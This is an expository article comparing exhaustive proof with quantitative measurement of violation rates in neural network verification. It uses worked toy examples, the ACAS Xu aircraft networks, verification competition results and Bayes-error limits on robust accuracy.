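# Quantitative verification of neural networks: measuring how often a property holds instead of proving that it always does

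## Proving a property for every input and measuring how often it holds

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as it should. Unlike testing, which runs the program on a selection of inputs, a proof covers every permitted input. Over the past decade, computer scientists have applied these methods to neural networks, the trained programs behind most current AI, and some have come to doubt that requiring a property to hold for every permitted input is the right standard for them. Quantitative verification instead aims to find out how often a network breaks a requirement, with a guarantee on the answer.

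Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020) briefly discuss neural networks in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, a survey of mathematical counting problems. They write that conventional verification ensures that a program works correctly for all input data, but that for neural networks "the existence of a few counterexamples seems acceptable". They give no argument for this, although they list self-driving cars among the likely uses a few lines earlier. Those who do argue for it, such as Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, mostly say that perfection is unattainable for large networks and that a small enough failure rate is acceptable.

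### Networks, properties and counterexamples

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list of numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that takes one number x, computes 2x + 1, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Practical networks chain together thousands or millions of such steps, and a training procedure adjusts their constants (the 2 and the 1 in this example) until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The constants don't change after training, so the trained network is a fixed function, like the small example. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores for the possible labels. The classifier picks the label with the highest score.

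One can sometimes prove that an ordinary program computes exactly the intended function. Albarghouthi explains that this is hopeless for a network that recognizes cats, because nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, which is why people train a network in the first place. People can instead write down properties, which are precise conditions on inputs and outputs that capture some part of good behaviour. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that choose one of five steering decisions so that an unmanned aircraft avoids a second aircraft, called the intruder. One sensible property is that the network should choose a right turn if the intruder approaches from the left. A counterexample is any allowed input on which the property fails, such as a combination of positions, headings and speeds where the intruder approaches from the left and the network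 doesn't choose a right turn.

Researchers have studied robustness more than any other property. It means that a small change to the input should not change the output. To make "small" precise, they fix a distance ε and take all inputs within that distance of a given input. This set is called the perturbation ball. Of the several ways to measure distance, one common choice lets each pixel of an image change by up to ε, independently of the others. Another treats the image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel and limits the straight-line distance to ε. A counterexample to robustness is called an adversarial example. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call the share of the ball that consists of adversarial examples the adversarial density.

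### The two questions as formulas

Write I for the set of allowed inputs and P(x) for the statement that the property holds at input x. Exhaustive verification tries to prove or refute

for all x in I, P(x).

A verification tool can prove the property or find a counterexample. If it runs out of time or gives up, the outcome is "unknown".

Quantitative verification needs two further ingredients. One is an input distribution D, the rule that fixes how much each input counts. The other is a threshold θ, the largest failure rate that someone is prepared to accept. The statement to settle is then

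the probability that P(x) fails, for x drawn from D, is at most θ.

That probability is the violation rate. Often there is no threshold, and the goal is to compute or estimate the rate. The simplest choice of D is uniform over I, so the violation rate is the share of I on which the property fails. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts asking whether a perturbation ball contains an adversarial example with asking what proportion of the ball consists of them. Zhao also distinguishes this local measure around one input from its average over all the inputs a network might receive.

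The violation rate and the yes-or-no answer can rank networks in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues sketch two classifiers, A and B, around the same image. A's nearest adversarial example is further away than B's, so A is safe in a larger ball. Beyond that distance, though, A gets most of the surrounding inputs wrong and B gets only a few wrong, so B has the lower adversarial density in the full ball.

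Some requirements can only be stated quantitatively. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) considers a network that makes hiring decisions, where the acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group must be at least, say, 80% of the rate for an advantaged one. Because this requirement compares rates across groups, no single applicant can be a counterexample to it.

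### A network small enough to check by hand

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and its output is ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8). The allowed inputs form a square with sides of length 1. The property is that the output is zero.

The property holds at most points of the square. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.8, so the output is zero. But at the corner (1, 1), the sum and the output are both 0.2. Exhaustive verification therefore ends with the result "violated, for example at (1, 1)".

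The quantitative result counts every point of the square equally. The property fails where x1 + x2 is greater than 1.8, which is a small right-angled triangle in the corner with its other two vertices at (0.8, 1) and (1, 0.8). Its legs have length 0.2, so its area is 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02, or 2% of the square. The network passes if θ is 5% but fails if θ is 1%.

The 2% depends on both the network and the input distribution, and it would be far higher if the inputs clustered near that corner. It also doesn't measure how bad a violation is, so an output of 0.001 counts as much as an output of 0.2.

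### Certain answers and probable ones

Nobody can read the answer for a real network off a drawing, so we need to know how far to trust the tool that computes it. Suppose a tool uses interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x1 and x2 both range from 0 to 1, then x1 + x2 − 1.8 ranges from −1.8 to 0.2, and the output ranges from 0 to 0.2. Interval bounds can be wider than the range of values that actually occur, so an upper bound of 0.2 doesn't show that a counterexample exists, and the tool has to return "unknown". If both inputs stay between 0 and 0.9, x1 + x2 − 1.8 is never positive, and the same calculation proves the property.

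Such a tool is sound, which means that whenever it reports a proof, the property holds. It is not complete, which means that it does not always reach an answer in finite time. The usual way to make it complete is to cut the input region into pieces and repeat the calculation on each. If one cuts the unit square into a 16-by-16 grid of equal squares, both inputs are at least 0.9375 throughout the top right square. The output there is at least 0.075, so every point in that square is a counterexample.

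A complete verification tool will eventually reach a verdict, but it may not do so within a time limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest between verification tools. One entrant, PyRAT, is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it will reach a verdict "given enough time". Every problem in the contest has a time limit, and a tool that hits it scores nothing. The organisers give soundness more weight, awarding 10 points for a correct verdict and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. Not every entrant is sound, however. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce the developer's description of SobolBox, a tool in the following year's contest that estimates the range of a network's outputs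 from sampled points and a search for extremes. When that range contains no violation, SobolBox reports that the property holds, a result the developer calls "high-confidence but unsound".

A quantitative answer can be as certain as a proof. In the example with 256 small squares, interval arithmetic proves the property on 246 of them, shows that 3 consist entirely of counterexamples, and leaves 7 undecided along the edge of the triangle. The violation rate must then lie between 3/256 and 10/256, or roughly between 1.2% and 3.9%. Smaller squares narrow the range. Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed ranges like this for real networks. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the same for inputs subject to Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. If the threshold θ is exactly equal to the true violation rate,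 which is 2% here, the procedure runs forever, because the lower end of the range stays below θ and the upper end stays above it, however small the squares. Boetius and colleagues have to rule out such ties to prove that their method is complete. They regard this as a mild restriction, since one can always shift the threshold a little.

The other way to get a number is to sample. If we draw 10,000 points at random from the unit square and run the network on each, about 200 of them (2%) will be counterexamples. In more than 99 out of 100 such experiments, the observed share will fall between 1.6% and 2.4%. This is a statistical guarantee, meaning that the answer is right with a stated probability, here 99%, over the method's random sampling. The 2% is how often the network violates the property, while the 99% is how reliable the measurement is.

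PROVERO, a tool built by Baluta and colleagues, gives guarantees of this kind. Its user chooses the threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. If the violation rate is at most θ, the tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate exceeds θ + η, it returns "no" with at least that probability. For rates between θ and θ + η, it guarantees neither answer. Confusingly, Baluta and colleagues call this soundness too. Boetius and colleagues call such methods "probably sound" and reserve "sound" for methods whose answers are certain, which seems the better usage.

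### The difference from test-set accuracy

Developers already publish a figure that resembles the violation rate and may seem easier to obtain. They hold back some labelled images during training, run the finished network on them, and report the share it labels correctly, so an accuracy of 98% can look like a violation rate of 2%.

Test accuracy by itself describes only the test images. Applying it to other images requires assuming that the test images are independent draws from a known source, and adding a margin of error. With both, test accuracy becomes a quantitative verification of one property, that the label is correct.

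In practice, quantitative verification differs from measuring accuracy on a test set mostly in the choice of property and inputs. A robustness check needs no human labels, since it only compares the network's output before and after a small change, and nearly all the inputs in a perturbation ball appear in no test set. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined "trojaned" networks, which an attacker has trained to give a chosen label to any image that contains a certain trigger pattern. The attack's success rate on test images stamped with the trigger could differ significantly from its success rate over all possible inputs containing the trigger. The paper's tool, NPAQ, estimates the second rate with a statistical guarantee.

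### When the violation rate is zero

If a property holds for every input, its violation rate is zero, but the converse is false in general. Setting θ to zero therefore doesn't quite turn the quantitative question back into the exhaustive one. Webb and colleagues write that a violation rate of exactly zero "corresponds to the classical notion of a formally verifiable network", which is nearly right. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, state only the direction that is true. They define a quantitative property as one that holds on at least a share p of the volume of the input set, and observe that a property that holds for every input also holds with p = 1.

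The small network shows why if we keep the unit square but change the property to "the output stays below 0.2". The output reaches 0.2 only at the corner (1, 1), and exhaustive verification finds this violation. But a single point has no area, so the violation rate is exactly zero, and random sampling will almost surely miss it. The same is true when all the counterexamples lie on a line in the square, or on a surface in a higher-dimensional space.

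Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) encountered this gap in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, where they trained networks to withstand all but a share ρ of the possible perturbations. Setting ρ to zero gave the worst case excluding sets of perturbations with probability zero, which they describe as a weaker adversary than the full worst case.

A violation rate of zero often does mean that there are no counterexamples. In the original example, the property failed wherever the output was above zero. The output changes gradually as the inputs change, so if it is above zero at one point, it is also above zero at nearby points, and together these fill some area. If D gives weight to every part of the square, the violation rate can therefore be zero only when there are no counterexamples. A zero rate can miss counterexamples when the property fails at the boundary value itself, as with "below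 0.2", or when D gives no weight to some region of allowed inputs.

A digital computer can represent only finitely many inputs, and NPAQ works on networks of this sort. If the input consists of n bits, Baluta and colleagues count the violating inputs and divide by 2ⁿ, so an exact count of zero means that no counterexample exists. But rounding in finite-precision arithmetic can create or remove a counterexample. At the corner (1, 1), standard double-precision arithmetic gives 2 − 1.8 = 0.19999999999999996, which is below 0.2, so the counterexample disappears. Single precision gives about 0.20000005, which is above 0.2, so the counterexample remains.

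The organisers of the verification contest tightened their rules in 2026 because of cases like this. They now run every submitted counterexample through one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample no longer counts as evidence against a rival's claimed proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes the contest reproducible but doesn't settle which verdict is right, because the verdict on inputs so close to the boundary can depend on the implementation.

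## The case for proving the absence of counterexamples

People who insist on proof usually have in mind systems like ACAS Xu, where one wrong output can lead to a midair collision. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. They call this insufficient to prove that a network with continuously varying inputs has no faulty behaviour. Even if 1.5 million randomly drawn encounters all ended well, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 2 in a million end badly, and that conclusion would apply only to encounters drawn in the same way.

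A proof needs no input distribution. Nobody knows in advance how often two aircraft will meet at a particular angle and speed, but a proof that the network always turns away from a nearby intruder holds regardless of the traffic. For the same reason, it holds against an attacker who picks the worst input.

A proof about one component can also be used in proofs about a larger system. If a controller provably never commands more than a certain acceleration, an engineer can rely on that limit when proving something about the rest of the vehicle. A violation rate is harder to reuse this way. The controller's outputs affect which inputs it receives next, so those inputs may not follow the distribution used to measure the rate.

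### How a verifier reaches a verdict

All this assumes that someone can obtain the proof. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 verification contest combined bound propagation with branch and bound. The small network from before can illustrate both techniques. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.8), and the property is again that the output is zero.

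Suppose first that the constant is 2.1 instead of 1.8. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, then proves the property in a single pass. Since x1 + x2 is at most 2, the sum inside the ReLU is at most −0.1, so the ReLU always returns zero.

With 1.8, interval arithmetic is again inconclusive, so the tool splits the problem. If it cuts the square at x1 = 0.5, the sum in the left half is at most 0.5 + 1 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the property holds there. The right half still has an upper bound of 0.2. Cutting it at x2 = 0.5 proves the lower part in the same way and leaves the top right quarter. The tool also tests individual points, and it stops when it finds that the corner (1, 1) gives an output of 0.2, which is a counterexample. Many tools search for counterexamples before splitting, by starting from an allowed input and repeatedly changing it slightly in the direction that brings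 the output closer to a violation.

The tool can split on the ReLU instead of the inputs. A ReLU is either inactive, when it returns zero, or active, when it passes its value on unchanged. In the inactive case, the property holds. In the active case, the network is the linear function x1 + x2 − 1.8, and a standard linear programming routine finds its maximum of 0.2 at the corner. Once a tool has fixed the case of every ReLU, only linear functions remain, so this kind of splitting eventually determines whether the property holds. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and tools rely on bounds to avoid checking most of them. With a constant of 2.1 instead of 1.8, for example, the bounds rule out the active case, so the tool doesn't need to split.

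Interval arithmetic often gives bounds that are too loose because it ignores that different parts of a network depend on the same inputs. For example, in a network that computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5) on the same square, the first term ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1.5. Interval arithmetic therefore gives an upper bound of 2, although the true maximum is 0.5.

The contest's winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each ReLU by linear functions instead. Here the first ReLU equals x1 + x2, because that sum is never negative on the square. The second is at least α(x1 + x2 − 0.5) for any slope α between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most (1 − α)(x1 + x2) + 0.5α, whose maximum on the square is 2 − 1.5α. A slope of 0 gives the interval bound of 2, and a slope of 1 gives the exact maximum, 0.5. In a large network, the tool adjusts the slopes with a gradient method to make the bounds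 as tight as it can, and splits only if they are still inconclusive.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

ACAS Xu originally stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that networks trained to imitate the table performed as well as the table in simulation. The version that Katz and colleagues examined consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each and takes up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course.

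Until then, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons (a network's units, of which ReLUs are one kind). Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

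Reluplex was tested on ten properties. For one of them, it proved that none of the 42 networks checked ever advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. It took more than five hours to prove that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four.

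One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks with a verdict. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. This counts against the view that a single counterexample means failure. But someone had to examine the counterexamples to decide that they were harmless, and a violation rate alone would not have settled that.

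In the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 combinations of these networks and properties, including every one on which Reluplex had run out of time. The limit was about two minutes per combination.

### Why some networks will always be hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known algorithm therefore takes exponential time on the worst instances, and a fast one would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

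One of the contest's benchmarks shows why verification is hard. It starts with a logic puzzle, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. Half of the network evaluates the clauses, and the other half rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. An expression such as x − ReLU(2x − 1) can rule them out because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier could also be used to solve the puzzle quickly.

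Restricting the networks doesn't make the problem much easier. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-hard even with a single layer and simple properties. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also repairs a gap in the earlier argument that a claimed counterexample can be checked quickly. Inputs are real numbers, so that argument needs a limit on the space required to write a counterexample down.

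But the worst case may not be typical. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 of the contest's puzzle networks, including some that encoded puzzles with as many as 100 variables.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 contest, compared with the seven that Kaulen and colleagues list for the year before. The main track had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit, typically between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, solved 46%, with only 544 proofs.

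The 94% is not an estimate of how often verification would succeed in practice. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark with two tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Other benchmarks are harder than average by design. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, the proposers removed all images for which a simple bound calculation was enough. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

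| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances α,β-CROWN solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 (larger photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

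The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the contest, although some of them let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers are far smaller, but their operations are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their proposers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible. Even VGG-16 is much smaller than current language models, which have billions of parameters.

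Sometimes a proof fails because the property is false. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be robust and easy to verify. One such network labelled 57% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When each colour value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 35% of the test images and ran out of time on 1.3%. For about a fifth of the test images, the network gave the right label but a counterexample existed within that range, so even a better verifier could not have proved robustness.

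Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, NeuralSAT 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. Agate's developer blames this partly on a last-minute bug. Vibecheck and PyRAT had no such errors. Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

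Rounding errors can also make a verdict unreliable. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its soundness was therefore not guaranteed. Until the organisers tightened their rules in 2026, the contest accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample just outside the allowed inputs. The input must now lie exactly within the limits.

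### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

Some properties can't be stated formally, and a faster verifier would not help with those. The property that matters for a self-driving car is something like "if there is a pedestrian in the image, the network detects it". Verifying it would require a formula that picks out all images with a pedestrian, and as with Albarghouthi's cats, no such formula exists. Researchers instead prove robustness around particular images, but a proof about one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't extend to a photograph of someone else.

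The traffic-sign benchmark shows how little the tools can prove. It has 45 instances (three networks, three images for each, and five sizes of perturbation), and no tool proved any of them. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves, which is closer to what a robot builder would want to know. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are minute, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

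Some researchers use a second network to generate the input images. In one benchmark, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The tool must then prove that the network being verified, which estimates the distance from the picture, comes close to the right answer. This reduces the problem to five inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 instances, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Each proof covers every picture the generator can produce from the stated inputs. Whether it applies to a real camera depends on how well the generator imitates one, which the proof does not establish.

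### Controllers with few inputs

Defenders of exhaustive verification can reply that many safety-critical networks do not take images as input. If a controller receives only a few distances, angles and speeds, its inputs have a clear meaning, so engineers can write down what it should do and check every case. The contest's cersyve benchmark contains networks meant to certify the safety of simple control systems. Its properties cover the entire range of states under consideration, with two to six variables per state, and three tools solved all 12 instances.

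An even simpler method for such networks is to limit the inputs to a finite set and test them all. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each input to the nearest value in the original lookup table before it enters the network. With 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and 4 for each of the two speeds, there are only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. They trained two networks of the ACAS Xu type and ran each on all of these inputs in under a second. Because this runs the network itself, floating-point rounding errors can't invalidate the result, provided that the test uses the same implementation as the aircraft. The method is infeasible for images, since even 100 pixels with two possible values each would give 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

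When every case can be enumerated, one calculation shows both whether a property always holds and how often it holds. Jia and Rinard's larger network chose the same action as the table for 98.54% of the entries. It chose a different action for the remaining 12,600 or so, and an engineer could inspect all of them.

Even so, checking a controller's individual outputs doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most work on these networks had checked only individual outputs. They analysed the networks together with a model of the moving aircraft, working backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them, and found cases in which aircraft following the early prototype collided. The networks also remain a proposal. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision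 Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of large lookup tables, and proposes a different way to compress them.

Bak and Tran's result is a reason to prove more, and a separate annual competition is devoted to proofs about a controller and its vehicle together. According to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the tools bound the controller's outputs, use a model of the vehicle to compute all the states it could reach by the next time step, feed these back into the controller, and repeat. In one example, a network controls a car's speed and the car in front suddenly slows down. Three tools each took at most 3.2 seconds to prove that the car keeps its safe distance for the next five seconds, from every starting position and speed in a stated range. A fourth proved it for a variant in which the network updates continuously.

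In another example, a network tells a pilot whether to climb or descend. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending at one of four speeds. For a pilot who always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, three tools proved that the aircraft stays more than 100 feet from the intruder vertically for ten seconds at the two slower speeds, and found violations at the two faster ones. When two of the tools were run for the worst permitted acceleration instead, they proved this separation only for the slowest descent.

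These systems are small. Sasaki and colleagues note that no controller in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The bounds also tend to widen with every time step, and a spacecraft-docking problem with only four state variables remained unsolved in 2026.

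## The case for accepting some counterexamples and measuring their frequency

The argument for measuring usually starts from networks much larger than these controllers. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They think it is almost certainly infeasible to train such a network never to misclassify anything. Even if a perfect one existed, it would probably be too large to prove perfect. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to put on the road, and Webb and colleagues want to inform that decision by estimating how often the network fails.

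### The premises

Training adjusts a network to do well on average over a sample of examples, and nothing in the usual procedure makes it satisfy a property at every input. In their paper on NPAQ, Baluta and colleagues therefore call the existence of counterexamples "not unexpected" and ask whether there are enough to be statistically significant. They add that developers often claim only that a system satisfies a property with high probability. This describes developers' claims fairly, but it doesn't show that anyone else should accept this weaker standard.

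A verdict of "violated" is also of little use for comparing networks. If one network fails on one input in a hundred and another on one in a billion, exhaustive verification gives both the same verdict. Baluta and colleagues used NPAQ to compare ordinary networks with networks trained in two ways meant to make them more robust. The specially trained networks had more adversarial examples, so by this measure they were less robust than the ordinary ones. A yes-or-no check would have missed this difference.

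Some defences against attack also depend on frequencies. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and outputs the label that the network gives most often. Baluta and colleagues point out in their PROVERO paper that this works best with a network that gets few of the surrounding inputs wrong. Of the two classifiers described earlier, B is therefore the better choice for smoothing, even though its nearest adversarial example is closer than A's.

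The premise that proof methods can't handle the networks in use is weaker than it was in 2018, when Webb and colleagues reported that exact methods could not handle common image classifiers. The tool α,β-CROWN has since proved properties of VGG-16. But no tool has proved properties of the contest's traffic-sign networks, so the premise still seems right for the networks that process images from a self-driving car's cameras.

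A violation rate would therefore be informative, but concluding that a low rate is good enough also requires assuming that some level of risk is acceptable. Webb and colleagues say that most practical applications have such a level. Baluta and colleagues write that for many applications, knowing that the chance of failure is "controllably small suffices for deployment", and mention proposals for road safety standards to set maximum failure rates for a car's perception system. Zhao thinks that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary where nobody is tampering with the inputs, and that keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough. None of them derives a threshold for any particular use.

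### Three meanings of "tolerated"

People who say that we can tolerate a network's counterexamples may mean that nobody can get rid of them, that they are too rare to do harm, or that whoever bears or regulates the risk has agreed to it. These claims need different evidence, and the first does not imply either of the others.

Suppose the best possible network misses one pedestrian in a hundred. Its errors are unavoidable, but a car that relied on it would still be dangerous. The sensible response would be to add other sensors, make the car drive more slowly, or not build it. All of these responses are consistent with Webb and colleagues' observation that a perfect classifier is infeasible.

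Rarity is a better reason to tolerate counterexamples, but how often an error occurs doesn't determine how much harm it does. A very rare error can kill someone. Katz and colleagues accepted the aircraft networks' counterexamples because the networks were biased towards their previous advice, not because the counterexamples were rare. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human supervisors. The same network error can therefore be harmless in one vehicle and fatal in another.

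Whether an error is permissible is a separate question from whether it is avoidable. Webb and colleagues leave that decision to the manufacturer, although pedestrians bear much of the risk and have no say in it. Zhao cites safety standards and two regulatory principles. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires people to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. GALE ("globally at least equivalent") requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. A car that is more dangerous than those already on the road would fail GALE even if its errors were unavoidable, whereas ALARP can permit avoidable errors if preventing them would be exorbitantly expensive.

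### Do overlapping classes make counterexamples unavoidable?

Webb and colleagues assert that perfect robustness is infeasible but don't prove it. Zhang and Sun (2024) looked for a proof in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given source of data. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. Zhang and Sun show a photograph that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. If 70% of such photographs show cats, a classifier does best by always answering "cat", which is wrong 30% of the time.

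Robustness can be unattainable even when the classes don't overlap. For example, suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right label is A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards. A classifier can get every input right, so the Bayes error is zero. If the label must also stay the same whenever the input changes by up to 0.05, this perfect classifier fails on the 10% of inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, because they have neighbours on the other side of the boundary. Moving the boundary doesn't help. Inputs that are robustly A must be at least 0.1 away from inputs that are robustly B, so no classifier can be both right and robust on more than 90% of the inputs.

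Zhang and Sun generalise this by treating a demand for robustness as spreading each input's label to all its neighbours, which blurs the classes together. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error. It raised the error from 5.39% to 9.66% in an artificial dataset with two classes of points in the plane, but only from 8.54% to 9.24% in another where the classes had smoother shapes.

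They then calculated a cap on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove that the perturbation ball contains no counterexample. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range, the cap was 67.49%. The best methods achieved 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023. If the cap is correct, then for about a third of the photographs, every possible network either gives the wrong label or has a counterexample nearby.

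But the cap's accuracy depends on the distribution of photographs, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimated it by spreading some probability around each image in the dataset. This is difficult for images with 3,072 colour values, and if the estimate spreads the probability too widely, the classes will seem to overlap when they don't.

Some researchers have objected that the classes in real datasets are well separated. If we removed all inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 from the example above, a classifier could be right and robust on the rest. Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing photographs always loses information, and that when people relabelled CIFAR-10, they disagreed about more than a third of the images. But this ambiguity also limits ordinary accuracy, and Zhang and Sun estimate that loss at no more than about 5%, while the cap implies a loss of 32.5%. Most of the difference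 would have to come from photographs of different classes that lie within 4/255 of each other in every colour value, and disagreement over labels doesn't show that many such photographs exist.

More recent results suggest that the cap is too low. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports on a network that gave the right label and withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on 72.41% of the CIFAR-10 test images, again with changes of up to 2/255. Attacks can miss counterexamples, so the true figure may be lower. But the network exceeds the cap unless AutoAttack missed a counterexample for about 1 in 15 of these images.

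The one-dimensional example also shows that an unavoidable counterexample need not be an error. The perfect classifier labels every input correctly but violates the robustness requirement for 10% of inputs, because the requirement is wrong near the boundary, where the label should change. Someone who discovers this can correct the requirement instead of tolerating violations, and Zhang and Sun suggest that the definition of robustness may need rethinking.

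### Allowing a small share of each ball to fail

In a follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, Zhang and Sun (2024) allowed counterexamples to make up as much as a share κ of each ball. They found that a cap remains, because ambiguous images still reduce accuracy, but that it rises with κ. For the two image datasets they studied, with κ at 10%, the cap was over 27% higher than the worst-case cap and close to the cap on ordinary accuracy.

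Their explanation begins with the best possible classifier for this looser requirement, which gives each input the label that is most common around it. They prove that wherever this classifier meets the requirement, it has no counterexamples at all within a smaller ball. If each of n input values can change by up to ε, the smaller ball allows changes of up to

ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

The worst-case cap for the smaller ball is therefore also a cap for the looser requirement, and smaller balls have higher caps.

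The formula implies that accepting a few counterexamples relaxes the requirement greatly for images but very little for a small controller. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072, so a κ of 10% shrinks the ball to about 0.05% of its original radius. Even if only one input in a million may fail, the radius shrinks to about 0.4%. For a network with five inputs, like those for ACAS Xu, the same tolerance of one in a million leaves 93% of the radius.

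This happens because a high-dimensional box has so many corners. With n inputs, a smaller box that stretches from one corner to the centre contains only 1/2ⁿ of the volume, which is a quarter for two inputs and practically nothing for 3,072. Counterexamples can therefore lie very close to an image and still take up a negligible share of the ball around it, so a low share guarantees almost nothing about how close the nearest one is.

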